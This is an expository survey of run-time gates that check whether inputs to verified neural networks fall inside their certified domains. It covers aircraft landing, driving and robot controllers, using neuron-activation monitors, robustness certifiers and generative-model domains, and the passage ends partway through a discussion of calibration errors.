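# Checking at run time whether an input lies inside a system's certified domain

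## What a certified domain is and what a gate must decide

Formal verification of a neural network proves mathematically that the network behaves acceptably on every input in a stated set, called the certified domain. The proof does not cover inputs outside that domain, so relying on it at run time requires a gate, a mechanism that decides whether each incoming input belongs to the domain. The gate accepts or rejects the input, and after a rejection the system can hand over to a human, switch to a simpler controller or stop.

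*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) considers an aircraft landing by camera and describes a normal approach as a cone of positions and attitudes. The aircraft is between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles out, descends at an angle between 2.2 and 3.8 degrees, stays within 4 degrees to either side, and keeps its roll, pitch and yaw within similar limits. Suppose engineers have proved that a runway-finding network is accurate to within a fixed error on every image from inside this cone, and a pilot then descends at 4.5 degrees, which is steeper than the cone allows. The network still returns a runway position in the usual format, and nothing in that output shows that the proof does not cover it.

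The network's own confidence is a poor guide in such cases. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, trained a classifier on handwritten digits and then gave it 10,000 pictures of clothing. It classified about 4,000 of them as digits with a probability of 0.95 or more.

### What a verification result covers

Write f for the network, X for a set of inputs and ψ for the property that the output should have. The statement to prove, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, set it out, is:

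for every x in X, ψ(f(x)) holds.

A verifier usually searches X for a counterexample, an input x for which ψ(f(x)) fails. If it can show that none exists, the property is true on all of X. In the most studied case, local robustness, X contains every image within a small distance of one chosen image, and ψ requires the network to assign each of them the chosen image's correct class.

A toy example from the same paper shows the role of X. Two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each lie between −1 and 1. The network computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, then adds the two, so the output is 2x₁ and lies between −2 and 2. Interval bound propagation, a method that takes little compute, carries only a lower and an upper limit for each number from layer to layer. It treats y₁ and y₂ as unrelated, so it gives an output range of −4 to 4. If the property to prove is that the output stays below 3, a more precise method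 proves it, but interval bound propagation can only return "unknown". It is still sound, meaning that it never reports a false property as proved.

Outside X, the property happens to hold at x₁ = 1.4, where the output is 2.8, but fails at x₁ = 1.6, where the output is 3.2. The proof can't be used to distinguish these two inputs, because the only fact it uses about an input is that it lies in X.

Proofs about aircraft landing have the same structure but more components. In *NNLander-VeriF*, Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) wrote the geometry of a pinhole camera as a neural network with hand-set weights and joined it to a trained controller. The combined network takes the aircraft's state and returns a steering command. They divided the state space into 16 × 16 × 16 cubes and used the flight dynamics to calculate how much the command could vary within each cube before the aircraft risked reaching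 a state marked unsafe. A verifier then checked the network against each cube's limit. They report run times for 100 random cubes and for the first 500, at 76 seconds each on average, and conclude that the network is safe.

The system is safe for black-and-white images of 16 by 16 pixels, taken by a noise-free camera on an aircraft that points at the runway and flies at a constant 25 metres per second. These conditions are all part of the certified domain, as is the range of positions.

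In *Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis*, Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2023) build one image filter for each region of aircraft states. They prove that a filter isolates the runway when the aircraft is in the matching region and other objects keep clear of the runway's pixels. They claim no guarantee for an aircraft outside that region, and they add a second filter to test whether what remains in the image has the geometry of a runway.

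### Four sets of inputs

Several professions have a name for "the inputs we expect", and the names cover different sets.

The operational design domain (ODD) is an engineering specification of the conditions in which a system is meant to work. The idea comes from automated driving. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, adapt it to aviation as a list of parameters with permitted ranges. The parameters describe the environment, such as temperature or brightness; the operation, such as altitude and speed; and the health of the system, such as whether the design allows for a failed sensor. In practice the list is often incomplete. Cheng and colleagues observe that the ODD of a complex autonomous system often exists only implicitly, in the data the developers collected.

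An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same probability distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. There is no clear boundary between the two. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened test photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes. As the brightness increased in steps, a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, 55% and then 38%. The photographs did not plainly stop being in-distribution at any step.

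The same paper defines the model scope as the set of inputs x for which a particular network f gives the true answer Ω(x), so that f(x) = Ω(x). Retraining the network changes this set, and nobody can check directly in operation whether an input belongs to it without knowing the true answer. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) uses the term differently, calling an input "out-of-model-scope" when the network's internal representation of it lacks the features that the output stage relies on.

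Dario and colleagues treat the ODD, the training distribution and the model scope as sets of images and name a threat for each gap between them. An ODD violation is an image from conditions the ODD excludes. An OOD threat is an image from permitted conditions that the training data do not represent. An in-distribution error is an image that resembles the training data but on which the network still fails. For clarity, they draw the training distribution and the model scope wholly inside the ODD, though they acknowledge that this may not hold in practice. They then tried the scheme on runway images.

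The certified domain is a fourth set, different from the other three. The table gives example inputs for the mismatches that are most important for a gate.

| Inside | Outside | An input of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Training distribution | Model scope | An unaltered photograph of a frog that the network of Guérin and colleagues labels a ship |
| Model scope | Training distribution | A heavily brightened photograph of a cat that the same network still labels a cat |
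| Training distribution | ODD | A training image taken from outside the landing cone |
| ODD | Training distribution | A take-off from an airfield below sea level, where few recordings exist |
| ODD | Certified domain | An image from inside the cone with more noisy pixels than the proof allows |
| Certified domain | ODD | A perfect image from inside the cone, on an aircraft with a damaged control surface |
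| Model scope | Certified domain | The approach at 4.5 degrees, if the network happens to find the runway |
| Certified domain | Model scope | A state from which the controller provably avoids the unsafe state but misses the runway |

Some of these gaps are wide. When Dario and colleagues checked a public set of 12,212 synthetic landing images for training runway detectors, only 7,868 (64%) lay inside the landing cone. They discarded the rest. Without this check, over a third of the training images would have been outside the ODD. In a worked example by Kaakai and colleagues, the ODD instead extends beyond the usable training data. The ODD of a take-off component runs from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it, but there are too few data from below sea level to train on, so the designers restrict the learned model inside the component to altitudes of zero and up.

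Classifiers usually mislabel some in-distribution inputs, even in their own training set (*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, 2024). Guérin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network mislabelled 127 of its 50,000 training photographs.

The gap between the ODD and the certified domain is the easiest to overlook, since engineers may describe both with the same list of angles. But the network receives pixels, and the proof is about pixels. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, 2026) certifies a network that estimates a camera's pose (its position and orientation) relative to a flat object of known shape, such as a road sign. The guarantee requires the pose to lie in a bounded region, the object to be fully visible, and the real image to differ from the ideal one by no more than a fixed pixel budget. A large object in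 front of the sign, or a change in the overall lighting, exceeds the budget even when every angle is in range. A gate that only checks whether the position from satellite navigation is inside the cone will still pass an image from a smeared lens.

How the certified domain relates to the model scope depends largely on the property ψ. If ψ is full correctness, the certified domain lies inside the model scope, to the extent that the camera model is accurate. If ψ is weaker, such as avoiding one unsafe state, an input can lie in the certified domain and still get a bad answer.

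### The two errors of a gate

A false acceptance is when the gate accepts an input outside the domain, and a false alarm is when it rejects an input inside. In the landing case, a false alarm returns control to the pilot unnecessarily, while a false acceptance leaves the aircraft acting on an output that no proof covers.

The literature has no settled vocabulary for these errors. Guérin et al. and Dario et al. treat rejection as the positive result, so their "false positive" is a false alarm. In the detector benchmarks that report the FPR95 metric, acceptance is the positive result, so a "false positive" is a false acceptance.

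A gate is sound with respect to a domain if it never falsely accepts an input for that domain. Like a verifier's soundness, this rules out only one kind of error, so a gate that rejects every input is sound but useless.

Santa Cruz and colleagues present a useful gate and prove that it is sound. The gate estimates the camera's pose from the image, generates the ideal image for a fine grid of poses around that estimate, and accepts only if one of these matches the real image pixel for pixel. So whenever it accepts an image, it has found a pose inside the certified region that would produce exactly that image. The grid is fine enough that the ideal image cannot change by a whole pixel between a pose and its nearest grid point, so the gate never rejects a clean image from inside the region.

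Real cameras are noisy, so requiring an exact match rejects some images that are inside the domain. Allowing a set amount of difference lets the gate accept them, but the proof of soundness then no longer holds. Restoring the proof would require showing that every image without the target differs from all the generated images by more than the allowance. The researchers state this condition, but it does not hold automatically.

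Any claim that a gate is sound must specify the domain. A gate that correctly enforces a written ODD will still accept inputs that fit every listed range but should be excluded, because the engineers left a relevant parameter off the list. Kaakai and colleagues call these inputs novelty data. The gate will also accept a value that falls in range only because somebody entered it in the wrong unit.

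Guérin and colleagues measured how well a perfect detector for one domain works for another. Using the known labels of their test images, they simulated an OOD detector that rejects every outside image and accepts every inside one, and counted how many of the network's mistakes it caught across 27 outside datasets and two network designs. When the outside images showed new classes of object, on which the network cannot be right, the median share of mistakes caught was still below 93%. The share was even lower for blurred, brightened or deliberately manipulated images. A gate can therefore have no false acceptances relative to the training distribution but many relative to the model scope. The researchers conclude that a monitor should target the network's errors directly. That is a sensible aim for ordinary operation, but it does not replace a check of the certified domain, because an output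 at 4.5 degrees can be correct without being covered by the proof.

### AUC and FPR95

Most gates built from data score each input and accept it if the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold lets more inputs in, so false alarms fall and false acceptances rise.

AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the probability that a randomly chosen inside input gets a more inside-like score than a randomly chosen outside input. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. FPR95 is the share of outside inputs the gate accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of inside inputs. It is therefore the false-acceptance rate at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

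A detector can have a high AUC and a poor FPR95. Suppose there are 20 inside inputs and 10 outside inputs, which make 200 inside-outside pairs. Detector A scores 18 of the inside inputs above every outside input, and the other two above only two of the outside inputs. The inside input scores higher in 18 × 10 + 2 × 2 = 184 pairs, so the AUC is 0.92. But to accept 19 of the 20 inside inputs, the threshold must be low enough to accept at least one of those two. It then also accepts the eight outside inputs that score above them, so the FPR95 is 80%.

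In detector B, nine of the ten outside inputs score below all 20 inside inputs, and the tenth scores below only four. The outside input therefore scores lower in 9 × 20 + 4 = 184 of the 200 pairs, which again gives an AUC of 0.92. But the threshold that accepts 19 of the 20 inside inputs accepts only one of the ten outside inputs, an eighth as many as with the other detector.

At the 95% threshold, every accepted outside input scores higher than the 5% of inside inputs that are rejected. If F is the share of outside inputs accepted, the detector ranks at least 0.05 × F of all inside-outside pairs wrongly, so F can be at most 20 × (1 − AUC). An AUC of 0.99 is therefore compatible with an FPR95 as high as 20%, and an AUC of 0.95 or below does not rule out an FPR95 of 100%. Only an AUC above 0.9995 guarantees that fewer than 1% of outside inputs are accepted.

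FPR95 is measured at a 5% false-alarm rate, at which a camera taking ten images a second would produce an alarm every two seconds on average. An operator who finds that intolerable will lower the threshold and admit more outside inputs than the published figure suggests. Both numbers also depend on which outside inputs the tester collected. A detector that separates digits from clothing may do much worse at separating a 3.8-degree approach from a 3.9-degree one.

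### What the evidence has to settle

A gate raises three questions. The first is whether it can soundly decide if an input is in the certified domain. This looks easy when the domain is a range of angles and the sensor is trustworthy, but for a set without an agreed boundary, such as the training distribution, theorems limit what any detector can learn. The second is how often each kind of gate lets an outside input in, both when the change is natural and when an adversary designs it. The third is whether the gate itself can be certified. If the safety argument is "the network is proved correct on X, and the gate keeps it on X", the second half has no support unless the gate has been examined. Dario and colleagues hold that gates that check explicit rules on sensor readings can be verified and certified. Most gates that work on images learn their boundary from data, and whether those can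 be certified is a much harder question.

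## Domains that can be checked exactly, and monitors of neuron activity

A domain is easiest to check when engineers define it as limits on quantities the system measures. The landing cone limits six such quantities, so the gate makes twelve comparisons for each image. If the measurements are right, the gate never accepts a position outside the cone. However, the proof may also rely on assumptions about the sensors and the aircraft's motion that these limits don't cover.

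Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, design a robot controller so that its certified domain takes this form. The controller is split in two because verifiers cannot handle a foundation model, a very large network pretrained on broad data. A large network condenses the camera image and the instruction into a short list of numbers, the context vector. A small network with two layers of 32 units takes that vector and the safety sensor data, such as eleven laser distance readings, and outputs the action. The verifier analyses only the small network.

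The components of a context vector have no fixed meaning, so nobody can say which vectors are normal. Corsi and colleagues avoid this problem by using a squashing function to force every component into the range from −1 to 1 and requiring the safety property to hold for every vector in that range. The proof therefore covers any context vector the large network produces from the scene, including those that result from hallucinations, and whether an input lies in the certified domain depends on the sensor readings.

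Before deployment, the verifier divides the input space into rectangular regions where it has certified the property and a remainder where it has not. In operation, the gate checks whether the current input is in a certified region. If it is, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise a shield, a slower safety filter, checks the action and replaces it if it is unsafe. The shielded robots committed no safety violations in any of the test environments.

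The lookup is exact, but the certified regions may contain some bad inputs because the verifier is probabilistic. It guarantees, with probability at least δ, that violations fill at most a fraction ρ of the certified volume. How often the robot violates safety also depends on where it spends its time. The bound on that frequency is the product of ρ, the certified fraction of the input space, and the highest density with which the robot visits any part of that space. This density is 1 for a robot that spreads its time evenly, but at least 100 for one that spends all its time in a hundredth of the space, which makes the bound at least a hundred times weaker.

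### Why sets of images are harder

In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) call it practically impossible to write "the road bends sharply to the right" as inequalities on pixel values. One could instead let every pixel take any value from 0 to 1, so that the proof covers all images. They report that the verifier then always finds a counterexample, but that experts dismiss it as an image no road camera would record, such as one without texture.

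Size is also a problem, since these networks may process millions of pixels through many layers. Six years later, *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) gives similar reasons: network verification works only for networks of modest size, and realistic sensors are hard to model, especially when the environment disturbs them.

Santa Cruz and Shoukry dealt with this by modelling the camera, which limited them to tiny, noise-free images. Cheng, Huang and colleagues left the pixels out of the proof.

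### Proving a property for a box of neuron values

Their method applies to a network that reads a road image and directly returns driving quantities, such as the next waypoint. It relies on the layers near the output, which have fewer neurons and represent high-level features. It has four steps:

1. Choose a late layer, run the training images through the network, and record the smallest and largest value of each neuron. If a neuron's values run from −0.1 to 0.6, its interval is [−0.1, 0.6]. All the intervals together form a box.
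2. Train a small recogniser that reads the same layer and answers whether the input condition holds, for example whether the road bends to the right.
3. Ask a verifier whether any point in the box makes the recogniser answer yes and also makes the remaining layers produce a forbidden output. If there is no such point, the property holds on the whole box.
4. In operation, read the layer's values for each new image and reject the image if any value is outside its interval.

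They call this assume-guarantee verification. The proof assumes that the neuron values stay in the box, and the gate checks this for each image. In their 2023 tutorial, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan also widen each interval by a small margin that the designer can tune.

Engineers could instead compute a box that provably contains the layer's values for every possible image, and would then need no gate. But that box is usually so large that the proof fails. The recorded box is smaller because real road images produce a narrower range of values than arbitrary pixels do.

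A layer with two neurons, a and b, is enough to show how this works. Let the steering output be y = 2b − a − 0.5, where positive values steer right and negative values steer left. Suppose there are four training images:

| Training image | a | b | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight right bend | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Sharp right bend | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Sharp right bend | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Sharp right bend | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

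In the box, a ranges from 0.1 to 0.6 and b from 0.5 to 1.0. The smallest y in the box is −0.1, where a is largest (0.6) and b is smallest (0.5). If "hard left" means y below −0.2, no point in the box produces a hard left.

Suppose an attacker alters an image pixel by pixel until the layer's values are a = 0.55 and b = 0.52. The gate accepts the image, and y is −0.01, which may be the wrong direction for the road but isn't a hard left. No change to the image can get a hard left past the gate, because the later layers receive only a and b, and the proof covers every pair of values in the box. To push y below −0.2, the attacker has to move a or b out of its interval, and then the gate rejects the image.

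The certified domain is the set of images whose values at this layer lie in the box. The gate is sound for that domain and raises no false alarms, because it checks the definition directly. But the domain may also contain static noise or pictures of left-hand bends. An attacker could still make the car steer firmly right on a left-hand bend, because the proved property limits the output regardless of the scene.

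### The recogniser's errors

Most useful properties do refer to the scene. Suppose the car must never steer left on a sharp right bend, so y must stay above 0. The property fails on the full box, because y is −0.1 at one corner. The recogniser narrows the search to the part of the box where it outputs "sharp right bend". Suppose it does so whenever b is at least 0.6, which is correct for all four training images. The smallest y in that part is 0.1, so the verifier can prove the property.

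Then the camera records a sharp right bend in low sun, and the layer's values are a = 0.6 and b = 0.5. Both are inside their intervals, so the gate accepts the image. The recogniser fails to identify the image as a sharp right bend, and the car steers slightly left. The proof is correct, but it covers only the images that the recogniser identifies as sharp right bends.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues define γ as the probability that an input satisfies the condition but the recogniser outputs no. They claim the property only with probability 1 − γ, provided that the network also gives safe outputs on the recogniser's training data. The opposite error, outputting yes when the condition is false, is harmless because the proof then covers more inputs than necessary.

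γ can make the guarantee look better than it is, since it is a share of all inputs. If sharp right bends make up 2% of images and the recogniser misses half of them, γ is only 1%. The guarantee then holds "with 99% probability", yet it leaves half of the sharp right bends uncovered.

γ is also an average over ordinary driving, and an attacker does not choose images at random. An attacker who can alter the image can look for values inside the box where the recogniser gives the wrong answer. The protection against adversaries therefore extends to properties of the output alone, but not to properties whose condition depends on a learned recogniser.

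### What the method proved about Audi's network

Cheng, Huang and colleagues tried the method on a network that Audi had developed as a hot standby, a backup that runs alongside the main system. The network computes the next waypoint and the car's orientation. Its training data came from a stretch of the German A9 motorway and covered different lanes and weather conditions.

They proved, conditional on the gate, that the network cannot suggest steering far left when the road bends right. They could not prove that it never suggests steering straight ahead on such a bend, and they suspect the network itself is the main reason.

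For some conditions, they could not train a usable recogniser. Their recogniser for traffic in adjacent lanes, for example, did little better than chance. Their explanation is that a network trained to output a waypoint discards unrelated information before its last layers. Using a late layer keeps the proof small, but the layer may no longer hold information about the condition the property refers to. Moving to an earlier layer retains more of the scene at the expense of having more of the network to verify.

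The boxes were also often too coarse, because a box treats its neurons as independent and so includes values that never occurred together. In some cases the researchers also recorded the smallest and largest difference between neighbouring neurons. In the two-neuron example, b − a lies between 0.3 and 0.6 for all four training images. With that limit the smallest possible y is 0.3, so the network never steers left, and the proof no longer needs the recogniser. The image taken in low sun has a difference of −0.1, so the gate now rejects it.

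The paper reports neither γ nor a false-alarm rate for the Audi network. The experiment shows that such a proof is possible for a network of industrial size, but not how often the gate would interrupt a drive.

### Activation patterns and multiple boxes

A year earlier, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, had built a simpler gate with no proof about the network's output. It records only whether each neuron in a late layer is on (above zero) or off. For each class, it stores every on-off pattern that a correctly classified training image produced. In operation, it warns if a new image's pattern is not stored for the class the network predicts.

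The designer can loosen exact matching by also accepting patterns that differ from a stored one in a few positions. If the only stored pattern is 001, allowing one difference adds 101, 011 and 000. A binary decision diagram, a compact way to store sets of bit strings, keeps the lookup fast, but in practice it can handle only about 200 neurons.

They tested the gate on handwritten digits with a network that misclassified 1.19% of the validation images. The error rates below follow from their figures. A misclassified image counts as outside the domain, so the domain here is the model scope.

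| Differences allowed | Correctly classified images rejected | Misclassified images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.9% | 31% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 63% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 84% |

The paper highlights the last setting because the gate almost never issues a warning, and nearly a third of its warnings are for real mistakes. But at this setting the gate misses about five of every six mistakes.

*Prophecy* (2025), a tool for extracting rules from neuron activity, addresses these mistakes by learning one set of rules typical of correct classifications and another typical of incorrect ones. At run time it counts how many rules of each kind an input satisfies across the layers. It outputs "correct" or "incorrect", whichever kind has more matches, or "uncertain" if they tie. Because it learns the rules from examples, its output is a prediction rather than a proof.

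On-off patterns discard the size of each neuron's value. *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) keeps this information by drawing boxes around the values that training images produce. A class often produces separate groups of values, and a single box around all of them includes the empty space between. If one group lies near (0.02, 0.3) and another near (0.4, 0.5), a box around both accepts (0.2, 0.4), even though no training image produced anything close to it. The method therefore sorts each class's values into clusters and draws a box around each cluster, so the gate rejects that point.

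Checking a box takes two comparisons per neuron, and monitoring several layers took less than a millisecond per image. Henzinger and colleagues also tried octagons, which add limits on pairs of neurons. On the handwritten digits, boxes on four layers detected more unfamiliar classes than octagons on one layer, with fewer false alarms. The boxes took 2 seconds, compared with 121 for the octagons. The pattern monitor ran out of memory on a layer of 84 neurons.

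A recent version, *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026), scores each input by how many monitored values lie outside the best-fitting box, rather than accepting or rejecting it outright. To handle image networks, it summarises each channel (a map of where one feature appears in the image) by its smallest value, its largest value and the share of positions where it is active.

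With CIFAR-10 photographs as the inside inputs, the default version reaches an AUC of about 0.94 against very different images, such as digits and textures, and about 0.91 against similar photographs of other things. With CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the AUCs are 0.88 and 0.77. All four are too low to guarantee any limit on the FPR95.

Yahiaoui and colleagues also work out which inputs correspond to a box of neuron values. A ReLU network, which sets negative neuron values to zero, divides its input space into regions and computes a linear function on each. A box of neuron values therefore corresponds to a collection of flat-sided pieces, one for each region it touches. In principle, these pieces describe the accepted set exactly. But their number can double with each monitored neuron whose interval includes zero, so 40 such neurons could produce about a trillion pieces. The values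 they monitor in image networks are also rescaled, which makes some boundaries curved.

### What warnings and silence prove

The pattern monitor has what Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka call a "sure guarantee", meaning that any pattern it reports as unseen is absent from the stored set. They argue that this makes the monitor easier to certify than a statistical detector, because statistical claims may not hold when real driving differs from the test data.

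The guarantee holds, but it concerns only the training data, and an input can be new to the training data and still belong to the ODD or the model scope. In the test on traffic signs, exact matching produced warnings on 33% of the images. All of those images had unseen patterns, yet the network classified about nine in ten of them correctly.

Henzinger and colleagues prove a stronger result for boxes that have converged, meaning that no further input from a known class would enlarge them. With such boxes, every input the gate rejects falls outside the predicted class. But no finite set of images can show that the boxes have converged. In their experiments, they simulated convergence by also building the boxes from the test images.

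False alarms are also a practical problem. In *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng (2020) put a monitor on a vehicle on a laboratory race track and found that small changes in daylight could trigger warnings. To address this, Cheng enlarged the set of neuron values the monitor accepts. For each training image, the method computes an interval for each neuron that provably contains its value under any change of up to Δ to the pixels or to the values at an earlier layer. It then builds the monitor from these intervals instead of the single values. If a neuron could be either on or off within the permitted change, the version of the monitor that records on/off patterns accepts both.

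A warning now proves that no training image lies within Δ of the current one, measured at the chosen layer. On the track, false alarms fell from 0.62% of images to 0.125%. At ten images a second, that is a drop from one every 16 seconds to one every 80. The monitor detected darkness, a construction site and ice about as often as before. Some other monitors produced no false alarms, but rarely gave a warning.

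"Provably robust" in the title refers to false alarms. The proof shows that the gate accepts inputs close to the training data, but it does not limit which other inputs the gate accepts.

The absence of a warning is therefore only weak evidence that an input belongs to a known class. Henzinger and colleagues point out that a point outside the boxes is certainly not in the recorded set, but that being inside them doesn't establish a point's class. An image of an unknown object may happen to produce ordinary neuron values.

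In the assume-guarantee method, the verifier proves the output property for every input the monitor accepts, so the property holds whenever the monitor raises no alarm. This works only if the verified set contains every accepted input, and several of the improvements to monitors enlarge the accepted set. In the two-neuron example, widening each interval by 0.1 at both ends lets a reach 0.7 and b fall to 0.4. The output can then be −0.4, a hard left, so the original proof no longer covers every accepted input.

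Tolerating violations is worse. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan describe a monitor that accepts an input even if a few neurons are outside their ranges. If the two-neuron gate tolerated one violation, it would accept a = 5 with b = 0.5, which gives an output of −4.5. Yahiaoui and colleagues' score has the same effect whenever its threshold allows at least one violation. These changes may improve detection, but engineers who want to keep the proof have to verify the enlarged set.

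Using multiple boxes avoids this difficulty because an engineer can verify each box separately. The boxes also leave out the empty space between clusters, so some properties that fail on one large box may hold on all the small ones.

### Checking robustness for each input

A verifier can also run during operation. In *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020) compute a robustness radius for each input as it arrives. This is the largest distance within which every other input gets the same class, where distance means the largest change to any single pixel. Their gate rejects the input if its radius is below a threshold. The gate is sound for the set of inputs whose radius is at least the threshold, because the verifier proves that each accepted input belongs to that set.

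Liu and colleagues observed that correctly classified inputs tend to have larger radii than misclassified ones, so they want to use the radius to catch mistakes. With a threshold of 0.01 on handwritten digits, the gate rejected 3% of the correctly classified images, 75% of the misclassified ones, and between 95% and 100% of the adversarial images from each of four attacks. These figures come from 100 images of each kind.

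The method worked less well on CIFAR-10, where the network was only 74% accurate. The average radius was 0.0017 both for correctly classified images and for images from one of the attacks, so no threshold could reliably separate the two.

Exact checks are also slow. One check took 11 seconds on average for a network of about 100 neurons, and computing a radius takes several checks. An approximate verifier took less than a second on the same network. Some of its radii were zero, and the rest were between 44% and 100% of the exact ones. Because it never overestimates the radius, it can add false alarms but can't cause an input outside the robust set to be accepted.

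The researchers worried that an attacker who knew the method could search for adversarial images with large radii. They added a test of whether recent radii follow a normal distribution, as those of valid inputs did on 25 of their 34 networks. An input could then pass either by having a large radius or by fitting the recent pattern. The gate rejected all 400 adversarial images when they arrived one after another, following the valid ones, but only 28 on average when the researchers shuffled them together with the valid images. The combined test's radius threshold alone would have rejected all 400, along with 13 of the 100 valid images.

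*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of networks designed to be certifiable, points out that robustness is also different from correctness, which no current approach comes close to certifying. A network can classify a picture of a shirt as the digit 8 and keep doing so after any small change to the picture. Liu and colleagues exclude such inputs by studying only images that belong to one of the known classes.

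Newer methods make the check with much less computation. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) use a Lipschitz bound, a limit on how fast an output can change as the input changes. Before deployment, they compute a bound L once for the gap between each pair of class scores. At run time, the certifier accepts an output if the winning score leads each of the others by more than L times the permitted change. If the lead is 1.8 and L is 4, a change of up to 0.3 is safe, because it can shrink the lead by at most 1.2. A change of 0.5 could shrink the lead by 2, so the certifier rejects the output.

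Such a gate is sound only if its code is correct. Tobler and colleagues found errors in an earlier certifier that used the same idea. They repeatedly halved the weights in one layer of an ordinary digit-recognition network and doubled those in the next, which leaves the network's behaviour essentially unchanged. The old certifier then computed bounds that were far too small and reported that the network was correct and robust on 98.42% of 10,000 test images. The researchers found adversarial examples within the supposedly safe distance for 8,682 of the images it had certified. They wrote a new certifier that uses exact fractions to avoid rounding errors, and proved its code correct in Dafny, a language for writing verified programs.

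For controllers that act on measured states, run-time verification can cover the states the system may reach next. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) concerns neural networks that serve as safety certificates, functions meant to show that a controller keeps a system out of unsafe states. Proving such a function valid everywhere in advance takes a lot of computation. The monitor instead computes a region that contains every state the system could reach within a short time, and verifies the function only there. It repeats this as the system runs, so engineers can start the system without first finishing a proof for the whole state space.

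### Domains defined by a generative model

A generative model can describe realistic images without rules for pixels. *VeriFlow* (Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner, 2024) uses a flow model, a network that turns random points from a simple distribution over a latent space into realistic data and can also run backwards. The domain is a level set, which contains every image whose probability density under the model is above a threshold. The threshold is chosen so that the set contains a given share q of the total probability.

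Level sets of images are usually complicated shapes, but the researchers designed the flow so that these sets are simple in latent space. Each layer of the flow stretches volume by the same factor everywhere, so the latent points with the highest density map to the images with the highest density. If the simple distribution depends only on the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates, the level set in latent space contains every point whose sum is below a certain radius. Linear inequalities describe this set exactly. To verify a classifier, the researchers connect the flow's output to the classifier's input and use the verifier to check all latent points in the set.

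The same description could serve as a gate that runs the flow backwards on a new image, adds up the absolute values of the latent coordinates, and compares the sum with the radius. For two standard Laplace coordinates, the radius at q = 0.9 is about 3.89. The gate would accept the latent point (1.5, −2.0), whose sum is 3.5, and reject (3.0, −1.2), whose sum is 4.2. If the flow matched the real distribution perfectly, the gate would reject 10% of genuine inputs because q = 0.9.

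The experiments are still far from that. They use digit images of 10 by 10 pixels and the level set for q = 0.01, which contains the most typical 1% of digits. A gate that accepted only this set would reject 99% of genuine digits. The complete proofs don't cover even this whole set, because one of the verifiers, ERAN, could not represent its shape in the mode used. On larger inputs, the other verifier, Marabou, reached its 200-second limit on a proof that ERAN finished in 20 milliseconds.

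Restricting the domain with the flow model made the counterexamples more useful. The verifier returned recognisable digits that the classifier handled badly, which are failures an engineer can act on. Without the flow model, it returned noise that the classifier labelled as a digit.

A domain in latent space can also be hard to relate to the real world. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) raises this problem for world models, which learn to predict what a system will observe next. Their latent coordinates usually have no physical meaning, so an engineer cannot tell which conditions a guarantee over a set of them covers. A level set at least has a known share of the model's probability, but an engineer who knows that it contains 90% of the digits the model generates still cannot tell whether it includes digits written with a thick pen.

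## Monitoring the assumptions behind a verified control system

A proof of how a moving vehicle or robot behaves over time relies on a set of starting states, equations of motion and a model of the sensors. It holds only if the real system started in that set, moves as the equations predict and has sensor errors within the modelled limits. Santa Cruz and Shoukry's landing proof, for example, assumes a constant speed of 25 metres per second. A single camera image can't show whether the aircraft is flying at that speed, or whether a control surface has jammed.

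A gate that checks the assumptions behind a verified control system needs a sequence of observations. Those observations often don't show directly whether an assumption holds, so the gate may have to return a probability instead of a yes or no.

### Confidence composition

Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, set out a three-step method:

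1. Verify the system under explicit assumptions, and write the condition that guarantees safety as a logical formula over them.
2. For each assumption, build a monitor that estimates the probability that it holds, given the observations so far.
3. Combine these probabilities according to the formula.

Suppose a vehicle is provably safe if it started in the verified region (A) and at least one of its two range sensors works (B or C). The formula is then "A and (B or C)". The formula may be stricter than the condition the verifier proved, but not looser, so simplifying it can only shrink the certified domain.

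The monitors' probabilities are useful only if they match how often the assumptions hold. Write M for a monitor's output and A for its assumption. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the two:

ECE = average of |Pr(A given M) − M|.

The conservative calibration error, which Ruchkin and colleagues introduce, is the largest overstatement at any output p:

CCE = maximum over p of [p − Pr(A given M = p)].

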